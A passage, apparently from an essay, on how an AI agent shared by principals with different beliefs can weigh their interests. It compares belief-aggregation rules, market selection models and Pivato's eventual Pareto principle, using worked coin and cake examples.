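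Patience gives the loser no reason to stay when fewer cakes are left, or when the loss is as final as principal 1's on the slippery ice. The agreement then depends on whether the loser can leave. Critch and Russell defer to future work the more realistic case in which the principals keep some control over the system after building it.

The principals can allow for this in advance by limiting what each can lose. Suppose either of them could leave after seeing the colour of the cake and get something worth 10. The robot can persuade the loser to stay by tossing a fair coin to decide between sharing the cake and giving it all to the winner, as long as nobody can leave once the coin is tossed. This is worth 10 to the loser and 25 to the winner. Before seeing the cake, Alice and Bob each value the arrangement at 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, which is less than the 27 they would expect if nobody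 could leave but more than the 20 they would get by always sharing.

| What the loser could get by leaving | Worth of the best lasting agreement to each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27 |
| 10 | 23.5 |
| 20 | 20 |

If the loser could always get 20 by leaving, no bet on the colour would hold. The first view's advantage over plain sharing is so limited by how firmly the principals can commit to the agreement. Two people who share a domestic robot can probably rely on a contract and a court, but nations that share a powerful AI system have no court above them, and the one losing influence may be able to sabotage the system or build its own.

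### Evidence that moves forecasts but not values

Under separate averaging, the principal whose beliefs predict less well has less reason to leave. When the agent updates its average of the principals' beliefs by Bayes' rule, the coefficients on those beliefs shift just as the effective weights do under the first view, but the weights on the principals' utilities don't change. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, an agent that began with equal coefficients gives principal 1's beliefs a coefficient of 0.88 and assigns a probability of 0.59 to heads on the next toss. If the utility weights are equal, it still shares every cake.

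Principal 2 has lost influence over the agent's forecasts, but not over what the agent tries to achieve. The drawback is the same as when the robot refuses to bet, since Alice and Bob would both have preferred the bet at the start.

The shift in forecasts can still change decisions that have nothing to do with the coin. In the earlier project example, the agent averaged beliefs of 0.6 and 0.3 with equal coefficients and refused, because the result, 0.45, was below the roughly 0.55 it needed. If the coin tosses have moved its coefficients to 0.88 and 0.12, it puts the chance of success at about 0.56 and goes ahead. Principal 2 can fairly object that a hundred coin tosses shouldn't decide a question about the project. The shift makes sense only if someone who is right about coins is also more likely to be right about projects. This objection is weaker against the first view, because there the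 shift settles a bet, and people can bet on anything.

Dietrich's rule multiplies beliefs instead of adding them. With equal powers, it combines forecasts of 60% and 50% into one of about 55%. Because both principals are certain of their figures, the agent still predicts about 55% after any number of tosses. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, but the agent never learns which principal was right.

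### The same process in markets

Effective weights move much as money moves between traders. Suppose a good can be divided as finely as we like, and each principal's utility is the logarithm of the amount they get. If principal 1's effective weight is λ, the agent chooses principal 1's share c to maximise λ·log c + (1 − λ)·log(1 − c), and the best choice is c = λ. Each principal's share of the good therefore equals their effective weight.

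In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) analyze a market with the same arithmetic. The traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient. In each period they buy securities that each pay out only if a particular state occurs, and they divide their investment in proportion to their own probabilities for the states. When a state occurs, the ratio of two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. The price of each security is the average of the traders' probabilities for that state, weighted by wealth, so prices change exactly as the forecasts of someone who learns by Bayes' rule do.

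If people can trade on every event, a competitive market leads to a Pareto-optimal result, so it maximises the same kind of weighted sum as the first view's agent.

The idea that a group with different beliefs can act like one person goes back to Robert Wilson's 1968 work on syndicates, groups that make risky decisions together and share the proceeds. The traders with logarithmic utility are an example. Together they rank risky totals like one person whose probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Wilson tied this to linear contracts, under which each member's payoff in a given state is a fixed sum plus a fixed fraction of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected the result by showing that when beliefs differ, linear contracts are sufficient but not necessary. Such groups do not contradict Mongin's theorem, because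 they rank only totals, which their members then divide by betting with each other. Mongin's agent must also rank every possible division.

Economists have studied how such markets develop in the long run, partly to test an old argument that markets drive out people with wrong beliefs. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) showed that among traders who are equally patient and choose how much to save, those who predict inaccurately are driven out. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proved that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only patience and beliefs determine who survives. Among traders who learn by Bayes' rule and whose priors include the truth, the market favours those who considered fewer possibilities, like the principal in the table who knew the coin's rate from the start.

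Patience can make up for bad predictions. In *The Market Organism*, a trader survives only if no one else has a higher value of

log β − D(q, p),

where β is the trader's discount factor, the value of a unit of utility next period relative to one now. Suppose principal 1 predicts the coin perfectly and has a discount factor of 0.95, while principal 2 is certain of 50% and has a discount factor of 0.98. Principal 1's index is about −0.051 and principal 2's is about −0.040, so principal 1 eventually vanishes despite being right. A shared agent would do the same with such principals. Principal 1's effective weight would keep growing, but principal 1 would care so little about later periods that the agent would give nearly everything in them to principal 2.

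Selection also finds only the best predictor available, who may still be wrong. Suppose the true rate is 60%, and the two principals are certain of 50% and 70%. If they start with equal weight, their average is exactly right. But the divergence from the true rate is slightly smaller for 50% than for 70% (0.0201 against 0.0226), so the principal who says 50% eventually gets all the weight. Until then, who leads is largely a matter of chance. After 1,000 tosses, one principal has more than ten times the other's weight in about 87% of cases, and the leader is only slightly more likely to be the one who says 50%.

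*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* criticizes standard models of market selection because selecting the most accurate trader destroys any accuracy gained by balancing opposite biases. The same criticism applies to separate averaging with Bayes' rule, whose forecast would start at 60% and drift towards 50% or 70%. Dietrich's rule does better here because its forecast would stay at about 60.4%.

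The market results depend on conditions that a shared agent may not meet. People must be able to trade on every event, and the total amount to share must stay within fixed bounds. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of the field, explains how selection can fail when some trades are impossible. Traders who are too optimistic about an asset may push its price so high that well-informed traders prefer to consume now and save little, and the well-informed traders then vanish. Borovicka finds that selection can fail even when every trade is possible if people have recursive preferences, a common model in finance that separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to delay. For a broad range of plausible parameter values, traders with less accurate beliefs survive or even dominate.

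Models of complete markets also assume that people pay what they have promised. A trader who has sold all their income in the states they thought impossible has as much reason to default as principal 2 has to leave. The parallel therefore shows that an efficient arrangement between people with fixed, different beliefs tends to ruin all but one of them, unless they are evenly matched, and that somebody has to enforce the arrangement. It does not show that a shared agent's losing principals will stay.

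Some economists take this as a reason to restrict the bets. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) propose a way to rank market structures when people's beliefs differ, and use it to examine when borrowing limits, transaction costs and similar restrictions are justified. A shared agent could similarly be required to keep each principal's effective weight above a floor. With logarithmic utility, a floor of 0.1 would guarantee each of two principals a tenth of the good, however the coin landed. Both would consider the floor wasteful when they signed, since each is confident that only the other will ever need it.

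### Agreements that survive learning

A different approach is to honour only agreements that evidence will not undo. Pivato (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, considers a world that unfolds as a random process. People disagree about the laws governing it and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule as they watch. His "eventual Pareto" principle requires the agent to respect a shared preference only if it remains stable in the long run as people learn.

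One of the owners stops wanting to divide the cake by colour as soon as the colour is known, so their agreement on that plan does not hold. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob both start out unsure how often the coin lands heads, and both would rather they each get a prize if it lands heads than the same prize if it lands tails. If more tosses only strengthen that preference, the agent should respect it.

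Pivato proves that an agent following this principle must maximise a weighted sum of its principals' utilities. Apart from a weak compatibility condition, the principle does not restrict how the agent's beliefs relate to theirs. The agent can therefore base its beliefs on the evidence, and a principal who predicts badly does not lose any say over the agent's goals. Pivato and Tchouante group this result with their own and with Mongin and Pivato's, which have the same effect.

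This removes one reason to leave the agreement, since no principal has staked their influence on a forecast. A principal may still want to leave because they think the fixed weights are unfair or the agent's beliefs are wrong. The principle also gives little guidance when the agent must act early. If Alice and Bob have to choose a project before any evidence arrives, they may be unable to know what they would both prefer after a thousand observations. The only agreement they have may be one that would not survive those observations.
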